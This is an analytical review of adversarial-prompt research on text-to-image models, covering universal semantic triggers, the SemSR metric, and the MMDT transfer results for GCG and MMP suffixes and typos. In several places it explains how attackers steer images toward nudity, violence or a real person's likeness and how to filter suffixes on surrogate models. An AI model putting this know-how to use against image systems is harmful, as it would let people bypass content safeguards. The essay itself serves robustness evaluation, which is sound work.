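SemSR, the semantic shift rate, compares three pictures for each caption: one from the original caption, one from the caption with the trigger, and one from the version that names the theme. CLIP scores the similarity S between each picture and a fixed sentence, which for snow is "A picture of winter with snow". Then

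SemSR = [S(trigger) − S(original)] / [S(explicit) − S(original)]

Suppose the similarities are 0.18 for the original, 0.26 with the trigger and 0.28 for the explicit version. The result is

(0.26 − 0.18) / (0.28 − 0.18) = 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8

so the trigger moved the picture 80% as far as the open request did. A score of zero means that the trigger had no effect on the theme, and a negative score means that the picture moved away from it.

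Dividing by the explicit shift puts different themes on one scale, since CLIP's similarities may cover a wider range for snow than for a particular face. But it also magnifies small errors. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the trigger's similarity changes SemSR by 0.1. The problem is worse when the caption already describes the theme. For example, the original picture might score 0.27, the explicit one 0.28 and the triggered one 0.26. SemSR would then be −1, although all three pictures are full of snow. A tester can avoid this by averaging the similarities over all captions before dividing. Zhai and colleagues don't say whether they did, and they publish the ratios without the similarities.

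A SemSR of 0.8 can mean that every image moved 80% of the way to the target theme, or that 80 of 100 images moved all the way and the other 20 did not move. It therefore can't be read as an 80% success rate, and an operator who wants to know how often users will see the theme also needs a count of the images that show it.

SemSR also does not measure whether the original subject is still in the picture. Zhai and colleagues define a trigger's result as the original picture combined with the theme, and their search takes the whole caption into account. But the score compares the picture only with the sentence about the theme, so an empty snowfield could score as high as a man and a woman on a bike in the snow. Adding a second similarity score between the triggered picture and the original caption would fill this gap with almost no extra computation.

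### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Zhai and colleagues took 1,000 captions about people from Conceptual 12M for the search and another 1,000 from MS-COCO for the test. Both are large public collections of captioned images, and using a separate one for the test meant that the search couldn't tailor a trigger to the test captions. The main experiment put triggers of two, three and four tokens at the front of the caption. As a control, random tokens of the same length took the trigger's place. The SemSR scores were:

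| Theme | Four random tokens | Two-token trigger | Three-token trigger | Four-token trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Violence | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Ethnicity: white | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Ethnicity: Black | −0.03 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Public figure | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Oil painting | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.02 |
| Snow | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

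Random tokens, used as a control, never scored above 0.09 at any length, so it is the particular tokens the search chose, rather than nonsense in general, that make pictures snowy or violent. With four tokens, the weakest trigger still moved the pictures 63% as far as the explicit request did.

The oil-painting trigger scored slightly more than 1, so the explicit prompt it was measured against is not the "theoretical maximum" that Zhai and colleagues call it. That prompt is one crude way of asking for an oil painting, since it only adds a phrase to the front of an existing caption. A better-worded prompt might produce a stronger oil-painting effect, which would lower the trigger's score even if the triggered pictures stayed the same. The same may be true of the other themes.

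Zhai and colleagues conclude that styles are relatively easy to trigger and a specific person is the hardest. The public figure scored lowest with triggers of three and four tokens. This ranking is plausible because almost any picture can look like a painting, whereas a recognisable face needs many correct details, and the search couldn't use the person's name. But the study covered only seven themes, and similar themes can score very differently. With two-token triggers, the two ethnicities scored 0.88 and 0.12.

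Longer triggers usually worked better. Averaged over the seven themes, SemSR rose from 0.37 with two tokens to 0.63 with three and 0.80 with four, although the violence score dipped at three tokens and two others fell slightly at four. Dips of 0.01 or 0.04 may well be due to chance, because each figure is for the best trigger the search found, and there are no repeated searches to show how much the result depends on the random starting tokens.

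The scores probably wouldn't keep rising for long. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) used a related, non-adversarial search to find text prompts that reproduce a given picture. Longer prompts always matched the picture more closely in CLIP's embedding space, but the images Stable Diffusion generated from them didn't keep improving. Prompts of sixteen tokens generalised best. A trigger of that length would also be easy to notice in front of an ordinary caption, so an attacker has reasons to keep triggers short.

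### Where the trigger stands

A universal semantic trigger is supposed to work anywhere in a prompt, unlike a suffix, which has a fixed place. Zhai and colleagues tested this by searching for triggers at the front, in the middle (directly before the word for the person) and at the end of captions, then trying each one in all three positions. Triggers worked in every position, including those they hadn't been optimised for, so a filter that checks only the start or the end of a prompt would miss some of them.

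Triggers had a stronger effect at the front or in the middle of a caption than at the end, regardless of where the search had placed them. Zhai and colleagues suggest that this is because MS-COCO captions usually mention the person early, and a trigger works better close to the mention of what it changes. Another possible explanation is that each token's vector in CLIP's text encoder depends on the tokens before it, so a trigger can alter the vectors of only those caption words that come after it.

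Their captions can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the front of the caption is often also the place just before the person. Captions that mention the person last, such as "beside an old wooden boat stands a fisherman", could distinguish between them. The trigger should work best just before "fisherman" if closeness matters most, and at the front if order matters most.

Zhai and colleagues also put one trigger at the start of a caption and another at the end, and got pictures with both themes. They give a few examples but no scores. If this works reliably, an attacker with ten triggers could combine them much like words, producing 45 pairs of themes without any further search.

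### Checking the score against people

SemSR has an obvious weakness as evidence because CLIP is used in both the search and the scoring. The search makes vectors similar in CLIP's space, and CLIP is then used to score the resulting images. This is only partly circular, since the search uses only text and the effect has to persist through image generation to affect the score. But CLIP may still produce a high score for features that it associates with a theme and that people wouldn't notice. A common precaution is to score the images with a model that wasn't used in the search. Wen and colleagues did this with a larger version of OpenCLIP, which they describe as a neutral metric. Zhai and colleagues don't name the version of CLIP they used for scoring.

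Human evaluators saw pairs of pictures, one from the original caption and one from an altered caption, and chose the one that showed the theme more strongly. The chosen picture earned one point, and a tie gave each picture half a point. With 100 pairs per trigger, a score of 50 means no difference from the original. Three random tokens scored 50 or 51 on every theme, which is consistent with their SemSR of about zero.

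These scores can be put on roughly the same scale as SemSR by comparing the trigger's gain over 50 with the explicit version's gain:

rescaled score = (trigger score − 50) / (explicit score − 50)

For snow, the four-token trigger scored 90 and the explicit version 94, which gives 40 / 44 = 0.91. For the public figure, it is 19 / 36 = 0.53. The results for all the four-token triggers are:

| Theme | Trigger, judged by people | Explicit version, judged by people | Rescaled score | SemSR |
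|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 90 | 91.5 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Violence | 68.5 | 75.5 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Ethnicity: white | 67 | 67 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Ethnicity: Black | 90 | 93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Public figure | 69 | 86 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Oil painting | 97 | 97 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Snow | 90 | 94 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The two measures agree fairly well. Both rank oil painting first or tied for first, violence second to last and the public figure last. For most themes, human ratings of the triggers' similarity to the explicit version were higher than the SemSR scores, so CLIP didn't simply inflate the results. They differ most on nudity, at 0.96 against 0.73.

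These scores are generous partly because evaluators recorded only which picture showed more of the theme, not how much more. If the trigger produces light snow and the explicit version a blizzard, each earns one point against a summer scene. Evaluators also never compared the triggered picture directly with the explicit one, so the two scores of 97 for oil painting don't mean that the paintings were equally convincing.

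The same scores can supply the count that SemSR lacks. If W is the number of pairs the trigger won and L the number it lost, the scoring rule gives

W − L = 2 · (score − 50)

Out of 100 pairs, the snow trigger won 80 more than it lost, the public figure trigger 38 more, and the white ethnicity trigger 34 more. The explicit version for white ethnicity did no better, probably because many of the original pictures already showed white people. A rescaled score of 1.00 therefore describes a large effect for oil painting (94 more wins than losses) and a modest one for white ethnicity.

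With only 100 pairs, the four-point gap between the snow trigger and the explicit request could be chance. For the public figure, openly naming the person works better than the trigger, and the 17-point gap is too large to be chance. Even with no ties, which would make the scores as uncertain as possible, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points.

SemSR can mislead when the theme is a public figure. The three-token trigger for that theme scored 0.33, which could be read as a third of the way to a likeness, but people gave it just 54.5 points, or nine more wins than losses. An image that is only a third of the way to a likeness may not be recognisable as anyone. Human judgement or a face-recognition program would be a better test for a theme like this, while SemSR seems adequate for snow and oil painting.

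### How universal the triggers are

All 2,000 captions in the study concerned people. The test shows that a trigger generalizes to new captions about people from a different collection, but not that a snow trigger would work on prompts for a lighthouse or a plate of food, or on a page of instructions for a logo. Zhai and colleagues built the explicit sentences for five of the seven themes around words for people, so those triggers may depend on the prompt including a person. The snow and oil-painting triggers look more likely to work on other subjects, but nobody has reported results for this.

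The closest figures come from Yang and colleagues, who tested suffixes built for one subject on three others in Stable Diffusion 1.4. An image counted as a success only if an object detector found the new subject and no longer found the original. A suffix built to turn a dog into a person succeeded in 99% of 300 images when attached to prompts for a car, a bird and a knife. A suffix built to turn a knife into a car succeeded in 34%. On the prompts they were built for, the suffixes averaged 81.8%.

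These suffixes weren't designed to be universal, so their partial success suggests that suffixes can generalize to some extent without being designed to. But how well they generalize varies far too much for a tester to rely on it. A good trigger test would score people, animals, buildings and indoor scenes separately, since a trigger could have a respectable average score and still do nothing on one type of prompt.

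Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) had already reported what they called universal token embeddings in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*. They added a single learned vector to the encoded prompt, and the model drew a chosen object instead of what the prompt described. The vector doesn't correspond to any token, so an attacker can't type it into a prompt box and needs to run the model or have some other way to insert it. Liu and colleagues demonstrated universality only with examples. Zhai and colleagues added a search that returns tokens a user can type, and they measured universality over many captions.

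### SDXL, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Midjourney

The study's abstract says that mainstream open-source text-to-image models are vulnerable. The evidence beyond Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a short appendix on SDXL 1.0, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a latent diffusion model that uses Google's BERT language model as its text encoder. For each model, the appendix shows sample images that a trigger has changed, but it gives no SemSR scores, human comparisons, random-token controls or failure counts.

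Sample pictures can show that an attack is possible. If the same kind of search finds a working trigger for a BERT-based model, the weakness isn't peculiar to CLIP, which is the most interesting point in the appendix. But people choose the pictures that go into a figure, so the samples don't show how often a trigger works. Triggers that work on 10% and 90% of captions can both supply a few good examples.

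Zhai and colleagues also ran a separate search for each model, so their pictures don't show whether a trigger found on Stable Diffusion 1.4 works on SDXL. Without scores, the pictures also don't show which model is easier to steer. Yang and colleagues did measure how well their prompt-specific suffixes transfer between models, and success fell from 81.8% on version 1.4 to 50.4% when the same suffixes were used on version 2.1.

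The paper is also unclear about the encoders. According to the appendix, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1 have the same CLIP text encoder as version 1.4, but with different structures and parameters. Taken literally, this contradicts the paper's own table of encoders, so Zhai and colleagues may have meant only that all three models use CLIP-type encoders. The ambiguity matters for SDXL because they don't specify whether the search targeted the encoder it shares with version 1.4, its larger one or both. If the search used only the shared encoder, success would mean that compromising one encoder is enough to steer a model that also uses another.

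Zhai and colleagues came closest to testing transfer when they tried triggers for two harmful themes and one sensitive theme on three versions of Midjourney, whose weights are private. The nudity trigger failed on version 5, and the ethnicity trigger rarely worked on version 6. Other combinations succeeded, and the researchers judged Midjourney's defences inadequate overall. Again, the evidence is sample pictures. A failure on a hosted service is also hard to interpret, because the model may be robust to the trigger or another part of the service may have changed or blocked the prompt.

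### Newer models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the study, nor any test of universal semantic triggers on Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX or the models built on Qwen encoders. Work with similar names addresses other problems. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) plants backdoor triggers in the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 and then tests them. *Universally Unfiltered and Unseen* (2025) presents an attack that works across many inputs, but it is meant to defeat safety filters.

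The results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't be assumed to hold for newer models, which use text differently. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) describes two arrangements. The Stable Diffusion 3 family puts the vectors from two CLIP encoders and T5 in one long sequence. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 154 of the 410 positions come from CLIP and 256 from T5, according to *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026). FLUX.1 gives its image network the full sequence from T5 only, while CLIP supplies a single summary vector that scales and shifts the network's internal values. If a trigger fools CLIP, the error would reach FLUX.1's image network only through that vector, whereas in Stable Diffusion 1.4 CLIP provides all the text information.

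*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that FLUX's T5 encoder limits the transfer of many prompt attacks developed for CLIP-based models. This does not show that FLUX is robust, since an attacker can run a new search on T5. Liu and colleagues found that DeepFloyd IF, which uses T5-XXL, was nearly as easy to break with learned vectors as Stable Diffusion 2.1. People confirmed failures in 84.2% of searches on DeepFloyd and 87.5% on Stable Diffusion. It is less clear whether anyone can find typed tokens that do the same, because tokens offer far fewer possibilities than free vectors.

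Zhai and colleagues say their method needs only minimal changes for other encoders, but that may be optimistic for the newest ones. Their loss compares one vector per sentence, which CLIP supplies because OpenAI trained it to match whole captions with images. T5 and the Qwen encoders return a vector for every token, so a tester has to decide how to combine them, and a poor choice could make a model look robust only because the search optimized for the wrong target. The search also has to calculate gradients through the encoder, which takes little compute for CLIP but requires powerful hardware for the 24-billion-parameter encoder in FLUX.2 [dev].

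Qwen-Image wraps the prompt in a template with a fixed instruction and then discards the vectors for the first 34 tokens, according to *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*. A trigger search has to include the same template, because the instruction comes before the prompt and affects the vectors that remain. Otherwise, the search optimises the trigger for an input that the model never receives.

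Anyone who runs the test on several models should report more than SemSR. Suppose the original pictures from two models both score 0.18 for similarity to snow, and a trigger raises both to 0.21. If an explicit request for snow brings the first model to 0.28, its SemSR is 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.3. If the second model draws snow poorly and an explicit request brings it only to 0.22, its SemSR is 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75. The second model looks more than twice as vulnerable, although the trigger changed both scores by the same amount. Publishing the three similarities next to the ratio would let readers see this, and they could tell from a low explicit score that a model can barely draw the theme.

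## Giving many models the same adversarial prompts

Zhai and colleagues ran a new trigger search on every model. This shows what a determined attacker can do to each one, but a failed search may only mean that the search was poor. The alternative is to build one set of adversarial prompts and give it to every model. This takes much less work, because the tester only has to generate images and check them, and differences in scores can't be due to a luckier search on one model.

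For the adversarial-robustness part of *MMDT*, Xu and colleagues collected 2,848 prompts that had each fooled at least one surrogate model and gave them all to other models, including five open-source ones. They published enough detail for readers to recalculate the rankings, and the recalculated rankings don't support some of their conclusions.

### Building the prompts

Xu and colleagues began with pairs of short prompts based on MS-COCO. For objects, they filled templates like "a photo of a" with one of eleven kinds of object. For attributes, they changed a property such as the colour of a bus, and for spatial relations, they named two objects and their relative position. Each pair had a source prompt, whose image the attack was meant to disrupt, and a target prompt, which described what should appear instead. They kept only pairs for which the surrogate could generate correct images from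 both prompts.

They then searched for a suffix that would make the source prompt resemble the target. Writing p for the source prompt, s for the suffix, p* for the target prompt and x* for a picture that the surrogate drew from it, the aim was roughly to

maximise cos( T(p + s), T(p*) ) + cos( T(p + s), I(x*) )

where T turns text into a vector and I does the same for images. Two methods did the searching. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which was first designed to attack language models, uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tries them and keeps the best. MMP, the method of Yang and colleagues, treats the choice of token as if it could vary smoothly when it calculates gradients, a trick called straight-through estimation.

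The surrogates were Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenDalle, a hobbyist derivative of SDXL. Xu and colleagues also tried typos on them, for objects only. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Surrogate | Typos, objects | GCG, objects | GCG, attributes | GCG, spatial | MMP, objects | MMP, attributes | MMP, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 30.8% | 74.0% | 19.5% | 84.7% | 34.0% | 14.2% | 75.0% |
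| Stable Diffusion 2 | 51.2% | 78.0% | 64.2% | 91.3% | 52.0% | 15.5% | 67.0% |
| OpenDalle | 50.0% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 82.7% | 30.0% | 10.5% | 77.1% |

The test set consisted of the successful prompts, with 681 for objects, 813 for attributes and 1,354 for spatial relations. The published averages imply that about 1,740 came from GCG and 1,110 from MMP. These account for the whole set, so apparently the ranked models were never tested on the typos, and the ranking measures only resistance to suffixes.

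In the final test, the object detector also judged the spatial prompts, by the positions of the objects it found.

### What each model lost

The results for the open-source models, with DALL-E 3 for scale, were:

| Model | Benign accuracy | Robust accuracy | Drop in points | Drop as a share of benign accuracy | Drop in points, tasks counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 77.02% | 61.60% | 15.4 | 20.0% | 15.8 |
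| SDXL | 70.59% | 54.00% | 16.6 | 23.5% | 18.1 |
| Dreamlike | 63.33% | 48.70% | 14.6 | 23.1% | 16.7 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 66.08% | 46.80% | 19.3 | 29.2% | 20.2 |
| Openjourney | 63.14% | 46.22% | 16.9 | 26.8% | 19.6 |
| DALL-E 3 | 80.76% | 61.38% | 19.4 | 24.0% | 19.8 |

If only correct pictures matter, FLUX is clearly the best of the five open-source models, followed by SDXL. The five models keep the same order by robust accuracy when objects, attributes and spatial relations are weighted equally, although the gap between DeepFloyd and Openjourney is too small to be meaningful.

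FLUX has a smaller relative drop than Dreamlike, and also a smaller drop in points when the three tasks are weighted equally. Spatial prompts make up 48% of the set, and Dreamlike drew only 31% of them correctly before any attack, so its score on them could fall by at most 31 points.

FLUX's relative drop of 20.0% may be smaller than Dreamlike's 23.1% only by chance. If the prompts were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points for FLUX and nearly 4 for Dreamlike, more than enough to cover the gap. The true margins are probably wider, because the prompts are not independent. Eleven kinds of object form at most 110 ordered pairs, so many of the 681 object prompts must share both a subject and a target. DeepFloyd's 29.2% is far enough from FLUX's 20.0% to be a real difference on prompts like these.

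The choice of object pairs could matter a great deal. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (Shahgir, Kong and colleagues, 2023) also used suffixes to swap one object for another. The attack succeeded 60% of the time under some conditions and less than 5% of the time under others, and a swap could be easier in one direction than in the other. With only eleven kinds of object, a few easy or difficult swaps can noticeably change a model's average.

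DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 lost almost the same share of their correct pictures to adversarial suffixes, 23.9% and 24.0%. Xu and colleagues cite the two models as evidence that newer models in a family are more robust, because DALL-E 3's robust accuracy is much higher, at 61.38% against 46.66%. But DALL-E 2's accuracy was only 61.34% before the attack. DALL-E 3 draws better, but there is no sign that it resists suffixes better. Its score also reflects the language model that OpenAI's service uses to rewrite prompts before DALL-E 3 draws them.

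### Attributes suffer more than positions

The drops look quite different when the tasks are separated:

| Model | Objects, drop in points | Attributes, drop in points | Spatial, drop in points | Spatial accuracy before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 7.4 | 28.0 | 11.9 | 56.1% |
| SDXL | 13.9 | 31.3 | 9.1 | 44.3% |
| Dreamlike | 10.6 | 35.0 | 4.4 | 31.1% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 11.2 | 36.1 | 13.3 | 33.8% |
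| Openjourney | 15.4 | 39.0 | 4.5 | 28.6% |
| DALL-E 3 | 5.0 | 40.2 | 14.1 | 65.3% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that most models are more vulnerable on spatial relations and more resilient on objects, because robust accuracy is lowest for spatial prompts. But spatial accuracy was already low before the attack. Every model in the table lost the most points on attributes, by a wide margin. The relative drop was also largest on attributes for every model except DeepFloyd, which lost 39% of its correct spatial pictures and 37% of its correct attribute pictures.

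There is a further reason to distrust the spatial results. Suppose a surrogate draws a certain prompt correctly with probability q, and a suffix has no effect on that probability. The surrogate draws the clean prompt correctly once, so the prompt qualifies for the test. It then draws the prompt with the suffix, and by ordinary bad luck gets it wrong with probability

1 − q

If q is 0.3, 70% of useless suffixes will look like successful attacks, compared with 2% if q is 0.98. Fixing the seed wouldn't remove the problem entirely, since almost any change of wording can rearrange the picture, for example by moving a bird from the left of a vase to the right.

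Openjourney and Dreamlike, both fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5, drew about 30% of the clean spatial prompts correctly. If the surrogates were no better, suffixes with no effect would have been counted as successes about 70% of the time. MMP's success rates on spatial prompts were between 67% and 77%, so it is hard to tell how much its search achieved. GCG's rates were further above 70%, at 83% to 91%, which makes a real effect more plausible.

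Some of the spatial suffixes must have an effect, because FLUX's accuracy fell from 56% to 44%. But a suffix may not need to be optimised to have this effect. A string of random tokens might also make a model more likely to get the relation between two objects wrong, just by lengthening the prompt. *MMDT* has no random-token control like the one Zhai and colleagues used, so its results don't show whether these particular suffixes lower accuracy more than any other nonsense text would.

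The attribute results are more convincing. The ranked models drew about 98% or more of the clean attribute prompts correctly, so few prompts could have passed by luck. Attribute prompts were also hard to attack. Apart from GCG on Stable Diffusion 2, no method succeeded on more than 20% of them. The attacks that did succeed transferred very well to the other models.

But these drops describe suffixes that had passed a severe filter. On prompts built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX's accuracy for attributes was 67%, about 31 points below its clean score. Only 19.5% of GCG's attribute attacks on that surrogate had worked. If the discarded suffixes would have done nothing to FLUX, sending it all of them would have cost about

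0.195 × 31 ≈ 6 points

The 31-point figure is the better guide for attackers who have a copy of Stable Diffusion, because they can filter their prompts on it first and send only those that remain. Attackers who copy an untested suffix from elsewhere should expect something closer to 6 points.

### Do the surrogates' relatives suffer more?

Prompts selected on these three surrogates may disadvantage related models, namely SDXL, which is the parent of OpenDalle, and Openjourney and Dreamlike, which descend from Stable Diffusion 1.5. FLUX is less closely related to the surrogates, and DeepFloyd, with its T5 encoder, is the most distant. FLUX's good score could therefore partly reflect how the prompts were chosen.

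Xu and colleagues published accuracies separately for each surrogate's prompts, which allows a rough check of whether suffixes transfer best within a model family. Object prompts built on OpenDalle fit that pattern, lowering accuracy by 13.9 points on SDXL and by 5.8 to 11.7 points on the other four open-source models. But Openjourney lost 21.6 points on object prompts built on Stable Diffusion 2 and only 11.5 on those built on version 1.5, its own parent. DeepFloyd, which should have been the safest, had the largest relative drop of all.

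So the bias is plausible, but relatedness doesn't explain the whole ranking. The check is only approximate because the published clean accuracies aren't broken down by surrogate. If the prompts from one surrogate were harder to begin with, they would appear to do more damage. A better design would be to build an equal number of prompts on FLUX, DeepFloyd and a Stable Diffusion model, test each set on the two models that weren't used to build it, and see whether the ranking stayed the same.

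### Which attacks transfer best

*MMDT* concludes that OpenDalle's prompts transfer best and that MMP transfers better than GCG. Both conclusions are based on overall averages, and most of the difference in each case is due to the mix of tasks.

FLUX's accuracy was 53.1% on prompts built with OpenDalle as the surrogate, against 66.8% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 71.0% for version 1.5, but the gap comes mostly from the mix of tasks. About 73% of OpenDalle's prompts are spatial, compared with 31% and 22% for the other two. When the three tasks count equally, FLUX scores 66.1%, 67.1% and 66.9%. DALL-E 3, by contrast, scores higher on OpenDalle's prompts (66.2%) than on those from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (60.6%).

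The comparison between MMP and GCG has the same flaw. About 57% of MMP's surviving prompts are spatial, against 41% of GCG's. The table compares the models' robust accuracies under both methods, where a lower score means a more effective attack:

| Model | GCG, overall | MMP, overall | GCG, tasks counted equally | MMP, tasks counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 64.5% | 57.0% | 67.4% | 66.5% |
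| SDXL | 56.7% | 49.5% | 59.7% | 58.9% |
| Dreamlike | 50.4% | 46.0% | 53.9% | 57.7% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 49.9% | 42.0% | 54.2% | 55.5% |
| Openjourney | 48.3% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 54.9% |

With equal weights, MMP's lead shrinks to less than a point on FLUX and SDXL, and GCG becomes the more effective method on the other three. On all five models, GCG's suffixes did more damage to objects and MMP's did more damage to spatial relations. The results for attributes were mixed.

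Even these figures favour MMP somewhat, because they ignore how many attempts failed on the surrogate. Suppose an attacker tries 100 object prompts with each method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and sends the survivors to FLUX. GCG would supply 74 survivors and MMP 34. FLUX's accuracy on object prompts was 9.4 points below its clean score for GCG and 3.5 points below it for MMP. Assuming that survivors from all three surrogates transfer about equally well, the extra failures are

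GCG: 74 × 0.094 ≈ 7
MMP: 34 × 0.035 ≈ 1

For spatial prompts, the same calculation gives about 7 extra failures for GCG and 12 for MMP, though some of these may come from the lucky survivors described above. A tester who can run only one method should therefore choose based on which kind of error matters. For a catalogue of single products, GCG is the better choice.

### Typos

Typos spoiled between 31% and 51% of Xu and colleagues' object prompts on the surrogate models. That is a high rate for such a small change, but these prompts were unusually easy to spoil. In a template like "a photo of a dog", the object's name is the only informative word, so a typo in it leaves the model with almost no information about what to draw. A longer prompt, such as "a dgo fetching a ball for its owner", contains other clues to what the animal is. The rates probably fall as prompts become more descriptive,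 though *MMDT* doesn't include that comparison.

The way typos are chosen also makes a large difference. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) reports an early test of human-like mistakes in prompts for Stable Diffusion. Attacks succeeded in 73% to 84% of cases, as judged by humans, when an algorithm searched for the most damaging mistakes, but random mistakes were much less effective.

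*ProTIP* is a method for measuring probabilistic robustness, the chance that a model copes with a random change to the prompt, with statistical guarantees. The difficulty is the cost of generating the images. To estimate that chance for a single prompt to within 5 points, a simple random sample needs up to

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384 typos

and a tester who draws ten images for each, to separate the effect of the typo from ordinary variation, must generate 3,840 pictures for one prompt. This is presumably why the searched-for worst case is so much more common in published tests.

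The two kinds of figure can lead an operator to very different conclusions. Suppose that one prompt in twenty contains a typo in an important word, that a random typo spoils 10% of pictures, and that some typo capable of spoiling the picture exists for 80% of prompts. An attack test would report 80%. The damage to ordinary customers would be

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

or one picture in 200, which they could often fix by correcting the word and trying again.

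Misspellings raise a different problem when the picture has to contain writing. A model should keep the error in a shop sign that is deliberately misspelt, but it should still draw a lighthouse when a description misspells the word. *Imag-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, compared requests for text with and without typos. For most levels of difficulty, the text in the images was much further from what was requested when the request contained typos. In 30% of cases, models introduced spelling errors that the prompt had not specified. A prompt enhancer that corrects spelling would help with the lighthouse but might ruin the sign, so a tester should score the two separately.

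### Odd wording without an attack

A prompt can confuse a model without an optimised suffix. In another part of *MMDT*, Xu and colleagues rewrote ordinary prompts in Shakespearean English or with rare words and sentence structures while keeping their meaning. They again selected prompts that surrogate models had drawn correctly in plain English but incorrectly after the rewrite. The 800 selected prompts included 200 each for general helpfulness, counting, spatial relations and attributes.

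DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3 performed best, with overall drops of about 17%. Every other model fell by more than 25% under at least one of the two styles. In the suffix test, by contrast, where the added text was nonsense, DeepFloyd had the largest relative drop. One possible explanation is that DeepFloyd's encoder was trained on a wide range of written text and can interpret unusual English, while a string of unrelated tokens has no meaning to interpret. A model's resistance to one kind of altered prompt is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to another. For an operator whose customers write in elaborate or old-fashioned language, the rewriting test is more relevant than the suffix test.

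Shakespearean prompts lowered most models' helpfulness and counting scores by over 10 points more than rare structures did, but DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3 were again exceptions. The two styles lowered scores for spatial relations and attributes by similar amounts.

*MMDT* also includes prompts with meaningless, unoptimised additions of programming symbols such as "#" and "//". FLUX drew 52.7% of these correctly, and the other open-source models scored between 37.8% and 40.8%. The results don't include scores for the same prompts without symbols, so they don't show whether the symbols did any harm. All the models did better on the prompts with symbols than on a separate set of difficult ordinary prompts, where FLUX scored 32.7%. The symbols can hardly have helped, so the two sets must differ in difficulty. The only safe conclusion is that FLUX is better at this set of prompts, whether or not the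 symbols affected the scores.

### Other ways of scoring the same weakness

*RT2I-Bench* (Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks by how well they work, how well they transfer, how noticeable they are and whether they produce wrong or toxic images. The most effective attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on most of the models tested.

Glentis and colleagues' headline figure of 60% looks far worse than the result in *MMDT*, where suffixes reduced the open-source models' correct pictures by 20% to 29%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the 60% describes the best attacks in Glentis and colleagues' comparison, while *MMDT* averages over all prompts that passed its filter, including those whose suffixes had little effect on any model but the surrogate. The 60% figure better indicates what a capable attacker who can choose among methods could do, but it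 doesn't estimate the effect of a typical adversarial prompt.

Glentis and colleagues also assembled a set of strong prompts that work across many systems, of which 1,439 produce mismatched or targeted images and 173 produce toxic ones. Choosing prompts that work widely reduces the dependence on a single family of surrogates, and a developer can use the set to check whether a change to a model has made it less vulnerable. However, the set is unsuitable for measuring how common the weakness is, because it leaves out prompts that failed on most systems. A 50% success rate would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points on the larger group and 7.5 on the toxic one, so differences between models would have to be much larger on the toxic prompts to be meaningful.

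*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao et al., 2025) presents *TrustGen*, a benchmark with no fixed list of prompts. It gathers material, builds test cases from it and varies their wording, so that developers can't simply train a model on the answers. However, different runs may use different prompts, so a new model should be tested alongside the old ones instead of being added to an earlier table of results.

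Its measure of robustness for image models is based on CLIPScore, which is the similarity that CLIP finds between a picture and its prompt. If C is the score before the prompt is altered and C′ the score afterwards, the robustness is

1 − |C′ − C| / C

The formula is convenient because it needs no object detector or list of questions, but it is an odd measure of damage, since a model that fails consistently can score well. If a good model draws the lighthouse with a CLIPScore of 0.30, and an altered prompt makes the lighthouse disappear and lowers the score to 0.24, the model's robustness is 0.80. A bad model whose original picture barely resembled a lighthouse might go from 0.20 to 0.19 and receive 0.95.

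Because of the absolute value, an improvement also counts against the model. If the altered wording produces a better picture and the score rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the robustness is again 0.80. The scale also has no obvious point at which a picture becomes wrong. CLIP gives even unrelated pictures and captions a positive similarity, so a complete failure may still score 0.6 or 0.7, and the models' scores bunch together near the top.

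CLIP is also weak at detecting the kinds of error that lowered models' scores most in *MMDT*. It often gives nearly the same score to a dog on the left of a chair and a dog on the right, and it can miss a colour that has moved from one object to another. A suffix that turned a black bike red might hardly affect the measure. Xu and colleagues used a detector and direct questions, which are better at finding such errors but also make mistakes.

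Huang and colleagues conclude that some open-source models now match or surpass leading proprietary ones in trustworthiness. Their conclusion is about overall scores, which combine robustness with truthfulness, safety, fairness and privacy, so a model can score well overall despite poor robustness. FLUX and DALL-E 3 scored almost the same in *MMDT* (61.60% and 61.38%), which is more direct evidence that an open-source model can match a proprietary one on adversarial prompts.

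### Extending the test to newer models

*MMDT* came out in March 2025, before the release of Qwen-Image, Z-Image and FLUX.2, so its ranking omits the open-source models people are now most likely to choose for a new project. Its prompts are easy to reuse, since a tester only needs to generate the images and run the two judges. But a good score from a new model would not show whether the model resists suffixes in general or is merely unaffected by those optimised for Stable Diffusion.

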